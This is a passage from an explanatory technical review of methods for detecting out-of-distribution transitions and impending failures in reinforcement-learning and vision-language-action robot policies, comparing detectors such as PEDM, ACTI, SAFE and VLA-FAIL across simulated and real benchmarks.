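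All three detectors measure how much a network's outputs vary. Besides an ensemble, they tested Monte Carlo Dropout, which runs one network repeatedly and switches off random units each time, and Monte Carlo DropConnect, which switches off random connections. These were their best results on the two physical tasks:

| Method | Cart and pole | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.993 (pole four times as long) | 0.619 (pole a tenth as long) |
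| DropConnect | 0.992 (gravity eight times as strong) | 0.726 (pole five times as long) |
| Dropout | 0.780 (a quarter of the force) | 0.727 (gravity five times as strong) |

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro concluded that ensembles detect best and give the most consistent results. The ensemble was the most consistent on both tasks, but on the pendulum it had the lowest AUROC of the three detectors. Each figure is also the highest AUROC across many altered versions of a task, up to 90 for the cart and pole, and with that many tests even a useless detector will do well on one by chance. If its measured AUROC varied around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of 90 independent results would be about 0.75, close to Dropout's best.

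Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, corrupted the sensor readings in seven simulated tasks instead of changing the physics. Their detector, RIQN, is a recurrent network that was later compared with the world-model bound. According to Nasvytis and colleagues, RIQN predicts several future states from all the states so far and uses the prediction error as its score. Its average AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.95 in every task, and Danesh and Fern reported that it beat several simpler detectors.

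Haider and colleagues could not reproduce these results, so they compared their own detector, PEDM, with the published figures. PEDM was better in three of the seven tasks and worse in four. It detected sudden noise almost perfectly, but its AUROC for a slowly drifting sensor was only 0.57 to 0.87 in six tasks. Drift also reduced the policies' rewards the least, so missing it may have done the least harm.

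### Changes to the dynamics

Corrupted readings resemble the posters more than the wet floor. To test changes in the dynamics, Haider and colleagues used the cart and pole, a running robot called HalfCheetah, and two robot arms called Pusher and Reacher. They changed the mass of the body, scaled, shifted or added noise to the actions, or applied a constant push. They fitted the detectors to 50 undisturbed episodes, and in each test episode the disturbance began at a random step and lasted until the end. The table gives AUROCs for severe disturbances, which altered the original values by up to 100%:

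| Detector | Cart and pole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Distance to nearest transitions | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Recurrent network that also sees actions | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Single Gaussian | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| RIQN | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

Haider and colleagues concluded from these results that a detector should predict the outcome of each action. On HalfCheetah, though, measuring the distance to stored transitions worked just as well. RIQN, which had done very well on noisy sensors, was close to chance in three of the four tasks. A ranking of detectors on one kind of fault may therefore not hold for another.

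With disturbances of only 1%, PEDM's AUROC fell to between 0.47 and 0.58. The policies' rewards barely changed, so Haider and colleagues consider these misses acceptable.

Haider and colleagues also tested whole gates, with thresholds set from familiar data. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most faults and most of its alarms are correct. On the cart and pole, a threshold at the highest calibration error scored 0.92, compared with 0.62 for a threshold at the average error. On HalfCheetah, the highest-error threshold scored 0.60 and the average-error threshold scored 0.83. They attribute this reversal to HalfCheetah's longer episodes, because the extra calibration steps pushed the maximum up.

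### Noise that persists from step to step

Nasvytis and colleagues object that most benchmarks add independent noise at every step, unlike their example of dust on a lens. They generated persistent errors with an autoregressive process:

e<sub>t</sub> = φe<sub>t−1</sub> + ε<sub>t</sub>

Here e<sub>t</sub> is the error at step t and ε<sub>t</sub> is fresh random noise. Each error is independent when φ = 0 and retains 95% of the previous error when φ = 0.95. In other tests, each error depended on the one two steps earlier. The policies trained with independent noise. The experimenters introduced the correlation at a random step but left the noise level unchanged, so a detector had to detect the correlation itself, not larger errors.

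Their detector, DEXTER, takes the last ten readings of each sensor and computes many statistics, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive readings. An isolation forest then scores these statistics. This algorithm splits the data at random values and treats a point as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest. A variant, DEXTER+C, keeps a cumulative sum of the scores.

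When each error in a stream of pure noise depended on the previous one, DEXTER's AUROC was 0.89 and PEDM's was 0.51. DEXTER also did best in 28 of 30 further settings, which had noise in the sensors or dynamics of simulated tasks. PEDM averaged 0.59 for noisy sensors and 0.57 for noisy dynamics. Nasvytis and colleagues concluded that detectors based on one-step predictions miss faults that build up over time. DEXTER also performed poorly in some settings, with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.70 when the noise affected Reacher's dynamics.

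They also ran both detectors on two of the tasks from Haider and colleagues. For severe disturbances, PEDM's average AUROC was 0.96 on the cart and pole and 0.89 on Reacher, almost the same as Haider and colleagues reported. PEDM is therefore one of the few detectors whose results a second group has confirmed.

A high AUROC did not ensure a quick alarm. With a cumulative sum added, PEDM detected severe disturbances of the cart and pole within three steps. On Reacher, it had an AUROC of at least 0.95 for four of the five severe disturbances, but the average delay before an alarm was about 50 steps for one of those four and more than 190 for the other three. Nasvytis and colleagues record the maximum episode length as the delay when there is no alarm, so the detector probably almost never raised an alarm in those three cases.

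On the cart and pole, DEXTER detected the severe version of each of the five disturbances less well than the minor version, with AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.71 for the severe versions and 0.72 to 0.76 for the minor ones. This is odd because a larger fault of the same kind should be easier to detect. DEXTER's score may have reflected something else that differed between the early and late parts of an episode. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest instead that DEXTER suits minor faults and PEDM severe ones, and that an agent could use both.

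*Guaranteeing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant and colleagues, 2025) defines a transition as out-of-distribution (OOD) when its probability has shifted. Its method combines conformal guarantees with a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that can learn a distribution of outcomes for given inputs, according to *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026). Successive transitions in one episode are usually not exchangeable, so an engineer relying on such a guarantee should check whether it is calculated over steps or whole episodes.

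### Scores that rise when nothing is wrong

Haider and colleagues, like Nasvytis and colleagues, count the steps before a fault as familiar and those after it as new. This comparison is unreliable if the novelty score changes during every episode anyway. Suppose the warehouse robot's tyres warm up as it drives, so its speed predictions get steadily worse. On a dry floor, its novelty scores over six steps are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. If an engineer introduces a fault at step 4 that has no effect, the six scores are unchanged, but the detector appears to detect the fault because the scores from step 4 onwards are higher than the earlier ones.

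If the engineer compares steps 4 to 6 with steps 1 to 3, every later score is higher than every earlier one, and the AUROC is a perfect 1. Matched-time evaluation compares the later steps with the same steps of an undisturbed trip instead:

| Effect of the fault on the score | Steps 4–6 with the fault | Steps 4–6 without it | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 | 0.5 |
| Adds 0.5 | 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 | 4, 5, 6 | 0.67 |
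| Adds 1.5 | 5.5, 6.5, 7.5 | 4, 5, 6 | 0.89 |

A useless detector now gets an AUROC of 0.5, as it should. But the AUROC for the fault that adds 0.5 to the score at every step is only 0.67, because it compares all the faulty steps with all the clean ones, including early faulty steps with late clean ones. Drift no longer makes a useless detector look successful, but it can still hide a real effect. Subtracting the usual score for each stage of the trip would prevent this. The scores would then be 0.5 with the fault and 0 without it, so the AUROC would be 1.

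Mittag and colleagues measured this problem in OOD-RL-Bench by labelling the later part of undisturbed lunar landings as faulty. A fair comparison should then give an AUROC of about 0.5. A detector based on Lyapunov divergence, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart, scored 0.81. PEDM and four other detectors scored between 0.64 and 0.68. With real faults, matched-time evaluation lowered the Lyapunov detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54 and PEDM's from 0.94 to 0.87.

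The older results for PEDM are probably more reliable than this suggests. The 1% disturbances that Haider and colleagues tested were so small that they were almost equivalent to no fault. PEDM's AUROC for them was between 0.47 and 0.58, but it would have been far from 0.5 if PEDM's score had drifted strongly. Several rival detectors had AUROCs below 0.35 on the cart and pole because their scores were high at the start of every episode. This drift probably also lowered their AUROCs for severe disturbances, which would make PEDM's lead look larger than it was.

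### Nine faults on a lunar lander

OOD-RL-Bench, published in July 2026, tests detectors on a single policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. The policy receives eight numbers, including position, speed and tilt, and fires the left, right or main engine, or none. Mittag and colleagues fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs of up to 500 steps. They then tested the detectors on nine faults, with 20 runs per fault and each fault starting at step 166. Five faults altered recorded sensor readings, and four acted on the spacecraft in flight. The next table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each fault. False-positive rates are measured at 95% detection, and the maximum delay is 334 steps.

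| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False-positive rate | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on all readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Some readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Readings randomly set to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
| All movements scaled up | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297.3 |
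| Engine control stuck | Kernel density | 0.919 | 51% | 45.3 |
| Scaling that builds up over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326.1 |
| Readings arrive late | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 322.8 |
| Movements scaled only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334.0 |

Faults that make the readings look strange were easy to detect. The time-series detector, which summarises recent readings by statistics such as their average and spread, separated three of these faults almost perfectly. Faults in the dynamics were harder to detect. PEDM had the best AUROC on most of them, but its strict threshold made it raise the alarm very late. When movements were scaled up, the time-series detector had nearly the same AUROC as PEDM, 0.899, and raised the alarm after 27 steps instead of 297, so it would be the better choice for a robot that needs to brake.

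The stuck engine control was an exception among the dynamics faults because a density estimate over states detected it best. The log records the policy's command but not the action the engine performed, so no detector could measure the mismatch directly. Mittag and colleagues explain that the fault soon pushed the lander into unusual states, which the density estimate detected. Detecting a fault through its consequences may be too late if the first consequence is a crash.

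Late readings were hard to detect because each one is a real earlier state of the same flight. The delay shows only as a mismatch between the reading and the current action.

The fault that depended on the main engine had the lowest AUROC, but the labels may partly explain this. Mittag and colleagues count every step after the start of the fault as faulty, including steps on which the main engine is off. Suppose the engine fires on 30% of those steps, and a detector gives them all very high scores but scores the rest like normal steps. Its AUROC would be about 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, even though it detects the fault every time the engine fires. This would matter little for a gate that stored the last few alarms, since it could continue to treat the flight as unusual between engine firings.

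Smaller faults are also harder to detect. When Mittag and colleagues multiplied every movement by 2.2, PEDM's AUROC was 0.93. It fell to 0.71 with a factor of 1.3 and to 0.61 with a factor of 1.15. A claim that PEDM can detect changed dynamics is therefore incomplete without the size of the change.

### Fifteen detectors in six environments

The lander results came from one policy, so a peculiarity of that policy could have affected the ranking. In their November 2026 study, Mittag and colleagues trained ten policies in each of six environments: the lander, a two-part pendulum called Acrobot, a simplified version of the game Breakout, and three simulated bodies called HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. They treated each policy as one statistical observation because episodes from the same policy are too similar to count as independent evidence.

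They also chose the sizes of the faults before running any detector, based on how much each fault changed the recorded behaviour. Of the 54 combinations of fault and environment, 15 failed this screening. Some faults became weaker at higher settings, for example, and others made the simulation unstable. The main results cover only the four faults that passed in all six environments: noisy readings, readings set to zero, a sudden shift in the readings, and a stuck control.

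The study introduces a detector called ACTI, short for Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility. Here is how it compared with a selection of the others under matched-time evaluation:

| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% detection | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| One network that predicts the next state | 0.911 | 24.0% | 11.8 |
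| DEXTER | 0.905 | 20.6% | 46.4 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 |
| Cumulative sum | 0.740 | 50.5% | 182.5 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.630 | 82.9% | 225.3 |

ACTI's lead was largest for the weakest faults, where its AUROC was 0.923, compared with 0.827 for PEDM and 0.780 for DEXTER. For the strongest faults, the gap shrank to between 0.01 and 0.02. ACTI was also much faster, scoring a transition in 1.7 microseconds, while PEDM took 222 microseconds and DEXTER about 18 milliseconds. All three fit within the tenth of a second that the warehouse robot has for each decision, but DEXTER slowed to 117 milliseconds in Breakout, which would exceed that limit.

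PEDM's delay was 12.5 steps in the newer study and 271.9 in the first benchmark. The two studies used different faults, environments and thresholds. Almost every detector in the newer study set its threshold at the 95th percentile of its calibration scores, while PEDM had previously used the maximum. The shorter delay supports the earlier explanation that the strict threshold had delayed the alarm.

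A delay of 11.1 steps is less impressive than it looks, because about 5% of normal steps exceed the new threshold. If those steps occurred independently, a detector that did not respond to the fault at all would still raise an alarm after 20 steps on average. False alarms usually come in clusters, so the wait would often be longer, but some alarms within a dozen steps may still be due to chance.

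The choice of faults also favours high scores. All four faults had a best AUROC of at least 0.919 on the lander in the first benchmark, and the two hardest faults from that benchmark are absent. The closest match to the wet floor, a change in how far each action moves the body, passed the screening in only three environments and doesn't count towards the 0.958. ACTI's AUROC for it was 0.96 on Acrobot but 0.81 on the lander. For late readings, ACTI scored about 0.68 on both the lander and Breakout, so the difficulty in the first benchmark wasn't limited to one policy. No detector scored above 0.65 on Acrobot when the dynamics changed only for certain actions.

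### Does it help to run time backwards?

ACTI's central idea is a way to handle transitions that are always hard to predict. When the robot brakes on the metal plate, its new speed is uncertain even if nothing has changed, so a large prediction error is only weak evidence of a change. But the previous speed is also hard to work out from the new one. If an agent measures how hard the transition is to predict forward and backward, then subtracts one from the other, the shared difficulty might cancel out and leave only what is unusual.

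ACTI therefore trains two networks. The forward network predicts the next state s′ from the state s and the action a, and the reverse network predicts s from s′ and a. Each yields a probability density, written q<sub>f</sub> for the forward network and q<sub>r</sub> for the reverse one. Their difference is

i = log q<sub>f</sub>(s′ | s, a) − log q<sub>r</sub>(s | s′, a)

Mittag and colleagues compare i with its usual value at the same step t of an undisturbed episode:

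z<sub>t</sub> = |i<sub>t</sub> − μ(t)| / σ(t)

where μ(t) and σ(t) are the average and standard deviation for that step. The final score is the mean of the last 20 values of z. If i is normally 2 at step 50 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 4 gives z = 4, and so does a value of 0. In Breakout, this two-sided distance had an AUROC of 0.92, while the raw difference was close to chance whichever sign they used.

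To find out which parts of ACTI help, they removed one part at a time:

| Part of the method | Effect on AUROC | Effect on delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over 20 steps | +0.040 | +4.0 |
| Including the action | +0.010 | −6.4 |
| Correcting for the usual value at each step | +0.009 | −16.4 |
| Subtracting the reverse network | −0.002 | +2.2 |

The first and third rows come from medium-sized faults, and the other two from faults of all sizes. Subtracting the reverse network, the step that gives the method its name, brought no benefit. A version with only the forward network did not differ significantly in AUROC, raised alarms slightly sooner, and did slightly better on AUPRC, which measures the share of alarms that are correct at different detection rates. Mittag and colleagues recommend this simpler version, though they caution that they have not proved the two equivalent. The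 95% interval for the difference in AUROC runs from −0.004 to +0.001, so any gain from the subtraction in these tests was probably tiny.

They suggest two reasons. Comparing each value with its usual level at that step may already remove much of the shared difficulty. The two networks also learn from the same transitions, so the reverse network may add little information.

Smoothing matters much more. On faults of medium size, averaging over 20 steps raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969, but it also raised the delay from 2.2 steps to 6.2. This gain in AUROC is almost the same as ACTI's overall lead over PEDM, which was 0.041. PEDM scores single transitions, so giving it the same smoothing might close much of the gap. The complete ACTI system beat PEDM as published, but the comparison doesn't show that ACTI's networks are better than PEDM's.

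Including the action brought a consistent but small gain. The policies nearly always chose the same action in the same state, so a network given the state could largely predict the action. The gain might be larger for a policy that varies its behaviour. In a pilot with one policy and no matched-time comparison, the gain had appeared to be 0.09, compared with 0.01 in the full study. Eight of the fifteen detectors in the full study, including ACTI and PEDM, also appeared to detect faults in undisturbed episodes when the comparison was within the episode. DEXTER did not, so drift is a less likely explanation for its odd results on minor faults, though that test didn't include the cart and pole.

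### How far the results carry over to a real robot

A false-positive rate of 12.8% is good for these benchmarks but far too high for a warehouse. At ten steps a second, more than one normal step a second would exceed the threshold. An engineer could raise the threshold, but the robot would then miss more than 5% of the faulty steps. That may be acceptable if a fault lasts for hundreds of steps, because the gate has to catch only one of them early enough. The gate would have far fewer chances to detect water half a metre from a rack.

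The engineer also needs examples of the fault to choose the threshold that catches 95% of faulty steps. In the simulations, the researchers know exactly when a fault begins, and two-thirds of each full-length test episode follows it, so faulty steps are far more common than they would be in a warehouse. The simulated faults also occur one at a time, and nearly all start abruptly, while a real robot might have worn tyres, a dirty lens and a damp floor on the same day.

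The two newest studies come from the same three researchers, who designed the faults, the evaluation and the winning detector, ACTI. Their choices could unintentionally favour ACTI. However, they fixed the three main comparisons before they saw any detector results, and they reported that their own central idea had failed. Nobody outside the group has yet confirmed ACTI's lead, and RIQN also looked strong until another group tried to reproduce its results. Readers can probably trust the negative result more than the exact size of ACTI's lead.

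Results on real hardware can also differ from those in simulation. Predicting the next state is among the best methods in simulation, but when the model car drove with socks on its wheels, its average prediction error hardly changed. A warehouse operator could run a similar matched test by driving the robot along the same route twice at the same speed, once on a dry floor and once with a stretch of it wet. Comparing the detector's scores at the same points on both trips would show whether it responds to the water. The robot should brake well away from the racks in case the detector doesn't work.

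## Does an unfamiliar situation mean that the policy will fail?

Suppose the operator runs this test and the detector's score rises wherever the floor is wet. The score may rise just as much beside a row of new posters, which the robot can safely ignore. A novelty score measures how far a situation differs from training, while the operator wants to know about competence, or how likely the policy is to succeed there. The two can differ in both directions:

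| | The policy works | The policy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar situation | Dry floor: the robot delivers as usual | Narrow aisle: the robot often scraped the shelves in training and still does |
| New situation | Posters: the robot drives past them | Wet floor: the robot brakes too late |

A novelty gate responds correctly to the dry floor and the wet floor. It may raise a needless alarm at the posters, and it fails to flag the scraping of shelves in the narrow aisle because such scraping is part of the training distribution.

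Most of a policy's failures can occur in familiar situations. Suppose 1% of trips are new, and the policy fails on half of those and on 2% of familiar trips. In 10,000 trips, it fails 50 times in new situations and 198 times in familiar ones. A perfect novelty detector would catch about a fifth of these failures, and half of its alarms would be for trips on which the policy would have succeeded.

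### Changes that make a task harder, easier or neither

One way to bring performance into the definition of novelty is to ask what a change does to the best solution. Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *NovGrid*, a tool that changes the rules of a grid world partway through training, distinguish three cases:

- A barrier novelty makes the best solution longer. For example, a door now needs two keys instead of one.
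- A shortcut novelty makes it shorter, as when a locked door no longer needs a key.
- A delta novelty leaves its length unchanged, as when a different key opens the door.

These classes describe the task but don't determine how well the old policy performs. An agent that still fetches a key for an unlocked door wastes some steps but reaches the goal. In another shortcut, each forward command moves the agent two cells instead of one, which can make it harder for the old policy to control the agent. Barriers also vary in their effects. The old policy always fails at a door that needs two keys, but it may only fail more often if its actions become unreliable.

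Balloch and colleagues tested a delta novelty on a 6-by-6 grid with two keys and one door. They trained an agent for 500,000 steps and then changed which key opened the door. The task was as hard as before, yet the agent's reward fell to 0.05, barely above the 0 that a random agent earned. It needed about 300,000 more steps to settle at a reward of about 0.8.

Moving the delivery point to an equally distant aisle would be a delta novelty for the warehouse robot, and just as bad for its old policy. But a robot that had practised with many delivery points might cope at once. An engineer therefore has to consider the policy as well as the change to predict whether a robot will cope.

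### Can a detector learn to predict failure?

An engineer can train a detector on the outcomes of past runs instead of measuring novelty. It could learn to ignore posters and raise an alarm in the narrow aisle. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) add in *VLA-FAIL* that a policy can fail because its successive plans contradict each other, even when nothing in view looks odd.

The main objection is that this requires examples of failure. Seligmann and colleagues avoid using such examples because collecting them is expensive and may be unsafe. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) adds that it is difficult to collect examples of every possible failure. If the warehouse robot's recorded failures are all scrapes against shelves, a detector trained on them may give a low failure score to a slide on oil.

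Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) argue in *SAFE* that different failures have something in common, at least inside vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA is a large neural network that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the carrot in the bowl", and outputs movements for a robot. *SAFE* reports that the internal features of these networks, the numbers they compute on the way to an action, carry information about success and failure that generalises across tasks. If so, a failure detector trained on some tasks could work on others.

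### Probes on internal features

SAFE leaves the policy unchanged and trains a probe, a small network f that converts the policy's internal features h<sub>t</sub> at step t into a failure score:

r<sub>t</sub> = f(h<sub>t</sub>)

The training data are recorded runs, each labeled as a success or a failure. In Gu and colleagues' examples, the score rises when the robot gets stuck during a grasp or repeatedly fails to pick up a carrot. It stops rising after a success.

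One label per run is a crude guide. If the robot picks up the carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, SAFE's training still treats the good grasp as part of a failure. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, compare only the highest score of a failed run with the highest score of a successful one:

loss = max(0, m − max r<sub>fail</sub> + max r<sub>success</sub>)

The margin m is the amount by which the first peak should exceed the second. With m = 0.5 and peaks of 0.8 and 0.4, the loss is 0.1, so training pushes the peaks further apart. The low scores during the good grasp add nothing to the loss. A second term is based on the step where a failed run's score jumps most, and it trains the average score after that step to be higher than the average before it.

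In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) ask people to mark when each failure begins in only 15% of the runs on the training tasks. To choose these runs, they first train the probe on rough labels that treat large or inconsistent movements as signs of failure, then pick the runs on which the probe is least certain.

The rough labels were unreliable by themselves. One version of the probe, trained only on these labels, had an average AUROC for individual steps of 0.71 on a policy called π0-FAST but 0.34 on the related π0, which is worse than chance. This is probably because the two policies fail differently. π0-FAST often swings the arm about, which is labelled as failure, while π0 tends to repeat the same unsuccessful grasp with consistent movements, so the labels can miss the failure.

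### Distance and consistency

VLA-FAIL combines two scores that need no failure data. One is the Mahalanobis distance from the training data, measured on features from the VLA's last layer. Many VLAs turn random noise into a plan of several actions, so their features can differ even when the camera image is the same. Seligmann and colleagues therefore compute the features from one fixed noise sample. They also calculate a distance for each action in the plan, each with its own mean and covariance, and use the largest as the score.

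The second score measures how closely successive plans agree. The robot carries out only the first few actions of each plan before making a new one, so the plans overlap. Suppose the robot's arm plans to move through positions 2, 4, 6 and 8 centimetres, and replans after the first two. If the new plan starts with 6 and 8, the plans agree. If it starts with 3 and 1, they differ by 3 and 7 centimetres, or 5 on average. Seligmann and colleagues divide this average by the range of movement in the overlapping part of the new plan, here 2 centimetres, which gives 2.5. Dividing by the range makes the same mismatch count for more during slow, precise work.

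A robot may also change its plan for a good reason, so VLA-FAIL smooths this score by giving each new reading a weight of 10%. A single reading of 2.5 therefore raises the smoothed score from 0 to only 0.25. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when either the distance or the smoothed inconsistency exceeds its own threshold.

### Alarm bands that follow the task

A failure score may be higher during a difficult grasp than while the arm is moving freely, even on a successful run. SAFE, Hide-and-Seek and FailureSpot therefore use functional conformal prediction, which extends the rank method for setting a threshold to whole curves of scores. In its simplest form, the threshold at step t is

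δ<sub>t</sub> = μ<sub>t</sub> + q

where μ<sub>t</sub> is the average score of successful runs at that step and q is a margin. To find q, the engineer measures how far each successful calibration run rises above the average at its worst step, and applies the rank formula to these numbers.

Suppose successful runs have average scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 at three steps, and q is 0.15. Adding q to each average gives thresholds of 0.25, 0.45 and 0.35, so a score of 0.4 is acceptable at the second step but triggers an alarm at the third. A constant threshold of 0.45 would not trigger that alarm.

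If new successful runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, at most a fraction α of them will raise a false alarm at any step. Like the guarantee of the rank method for whole trips, this guarantee does not limit how many failures the detector misses.

The band also relies on step 50 being roughly the same stage of the task in every run. Seligmann and colleagues use a constant threshold instead because their real-robot runs vary too much in length, for example when the robot has to work with a drawer.

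### Novelty scores and failure scores on the same tasks

Park and colleagues tested both kinds of detector on three policies, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. They used two sets of simulated tasks, LIBERO-10 and VLABench, and a real robot arm that handled cubes and kitchen objects. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't. In each cell, the first figure is for tasks the detector trained on and the second is for unseen tasks.

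| Detector | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | π0, LIBERO-10 | π0.5, VLABench | π0.5, real cubes | π0.5, real kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.67, 0.51 | 0.79, 0.63 | 0.64, 0.61 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.78, 0.63 |
| Distance to nearest examples | 0.76, 0.64 | 0.58, 0.62 | 0.54, 0.70 | 0.67, 0.66 | 0.69, 0.64 |
| LogpZO, a learned density score | 0.66, 0.55 | 0.79, 0.68 | 0.62, 0.67 | 0.70, 0.66 | 0.90, 0.84 |
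| SAFE (simple probe) | 0.82, 0.78 | 0.87, 0.80 | 0.79, 0.64 | 0.99, 0.80 | 0.78, 0.88 |
| Hide-and-Seek | 0.85, 0.83 | 0.89, 0.89 | 0.86, 0.71 | 0.97, 0.91 | 0.97, 0.97 |

On unseen tasks, the three novelty scores average between 0.61 and 0.68 across the five settings, compared with 0.78 for SAFE and 0.87 for Hide-and-Seek. The novelty scores probably do worse because every run on an unseen task is far from the training data, whether it succeeds or fails, so the Mahalanobis distance mostly detects that the task is new. For OpenVLA, the accuracy of this distance falls almost to chance.

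Detectors trained on failures don't always perform best. On the unseen VLABench tasks, measuring distance to the nearest examples worked better than SAFE and about as well as Hide-and-Seek. The design of the probe also matters. A version of SAFE with a memory of earlier steps scored 0.48 on these tasks, compared with 0.64 for the simple probe.

Ma and colleagues compared LogpZO with SAFE on LIBERO-10 as well, with 500 runs for each of three policies. They trained on 90 runs from three tasks and tested on seven unseen ones. These are AUROCs on the unseen tasks, first for telling failed runs from successful ones and then for telling failing steps from normal ones:

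| Detector | π0 | π0-FAST | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogpZO | 0.67, 0.70 | 0.81, 0.75 | 0.55, 0.63 |
| SAFE (simple probe) | 0.68, 0.77 | 0.70, 0.82 | 0.55, 0.65 |
| FailureSpot (simple probe) | 0.82, 0.91 | 0.83, 0.86 | 0.50, 0.63 |

Here the density score was about as good as SAFE at picking out failed runs, and clearly better on π0-FAST. SAFE was better at identifying the steps where a run was going wrong. FailureSpot did best on π0 and π0-FAST but was no better than chance at picking out failed runs on OpenVLA. SAFE was also close to chance on OpenVLA, although Park and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 0.78 for SAFE on unseen tasks with the same policy and benchmark. The measures differ, but a gap this large suggests that the result depends heavily on which runs and tasks are used to train the probe.

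Neither comparison properly tests whether failure data are necessary, because both research groups also gave LogpZO examples of failure, although it was designed to learn from successful runs alone. The tables show that a probe often makes better use of failure examples than a distance or a density does. Neither comparison tests a kind of failure missing from the training runs, where novelty scores should have the advantage.

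### How early does the alarm come?

At its most accurate threshold, FailureSpot raised alarms on failed runs, on average, before people judged that the failure had begun. This gives the robot a chance to stop in time, but some alarms could still have come late, because very early ones would offset them in the average.

Hide-and-Seek also raised alarms close to the point where a language model that watched the videos marked the start of the failure. It takes about 0.001 seconds per step, while a vision-language model that judged the camera images took 2.3 seconds and was less accurate, at 0.71 compared with 0.84.

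Seligmann and colleagues measure detection time from the start of the run, because the moment of failure is hard to define when a robot may retry. An alarm halfway through a run counts as 0.5 and a missed failure as 1. If a detector raises alarms at 20% and 50% of two failed runs and misses a third failure, its penalised detection time is (0.2 + 0.5 + 1) / 3, or about 0.57. They combine this time and the share of alarms that are correct into one score, calculated over many thresholds, where lower is better.

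They tested two policies, π0.5 and X-VLA, on six real tasks with about 80 runs each and on LIBERO-Plus, which adds disturbances to simulated tasks. In each cell of this selection, the first figure is the AUPRC and the second is the combined time measure:

| Policy and task | Distance | Consistency | Both (VLA-FAIL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA, LIBERO-Plus average | 0.87, 0.20 | 0.96, 0.27 | 0.94, 0.18 |
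| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus average | 0.64, 0.52 | 0.75, 0.46 | 0.72, 0.47 |
| π0.5, real "Stack T" task | 0.95, 0.10 | 0.95, 0.12 | 0.96, 0.10 |
| π0.5, real kitchen task | 0.62, 0.33 | 0.99, 0.17 | 0.74, 0.28 |

With X-VLA, the distance score gave earlier but less accurate alarms than the consistency score, and combining the two gave the earliest alarms. In the kitchen, adding distance to consistency made a nearly perfect detector much worse. An engineer who can't tell in advance which score suits a task may still prefer the combination, because each score detects failures that the other misses. Consistency works well when the arm moves jerkily, while distance is better suited to an arm that repeats the same futile movement. Computing both scores adds only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each decision.

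Seligmann and colleagues concede that both scores can miss failures in which a robot stops confidently or ignores its instruction. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) told π0 to put a bowl anywhere except on the plate, and its success rate fell from over 90% to around 50%. In the failed runs, the policy may have carried out the movement it had learned. Both scores could have missed such failures, because the scene and the motion would have looked familiar.

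### When deployment differs from calibration

The conformal guarantee fails when deployment runs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration runs. Suppose the peak scores of successful trips have a Gaussian distribution, and an engineer sets q so that 5% of those trips raise a false alarm. If new posters increase every score by one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises to about 26%, although the robot drives as well as before. A change that lowers the scores reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more failures.

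SAFECAST adds disturbed runs to the data for SAFE. Rajaprakash and colleagues put irrelevant objects in the scene or reword the instruction, then have the policy perform the task again instead of just editing the recordings, because the policy may act differently in the changed scene. They use these runs both to train the probe and to set the band.

They tested the detectors on LIBERO-Plus and on a real arm with new objects, clutter and different lighting. The table gives the F1 score and an area that summarises true-positive and false-positive rates. Both cover α from 10% to 90%. The area includes only the thresholds from those values, so an area below 0.5 doesn't mean that a detector is worse than chance.

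| Policy | SAFE | SAFECAST | F1 if every run raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.71, 0.33 | 0.75, 0.45 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.86, 0.59 | 0.87, 0.80 | 0.83 |
| π0, real | 0.41, 0.26 | 0.54, 0.38 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real | 0.75, 0.55 | 0.81, 0.67 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST did better than SAFE everywhere, though the large gain in area for OpenVLA was not statistically significant. On the real arm with π0, both had a lower F1 than an alarm that always goes off. Such an alarm scores well when failures are common, and the figures imply that about 58% of these runs failed. But SAFE's F1 was only 0.17 at α = 10%, which means that it caught roughly one failure in ten. SAFECAST caught about one in five.

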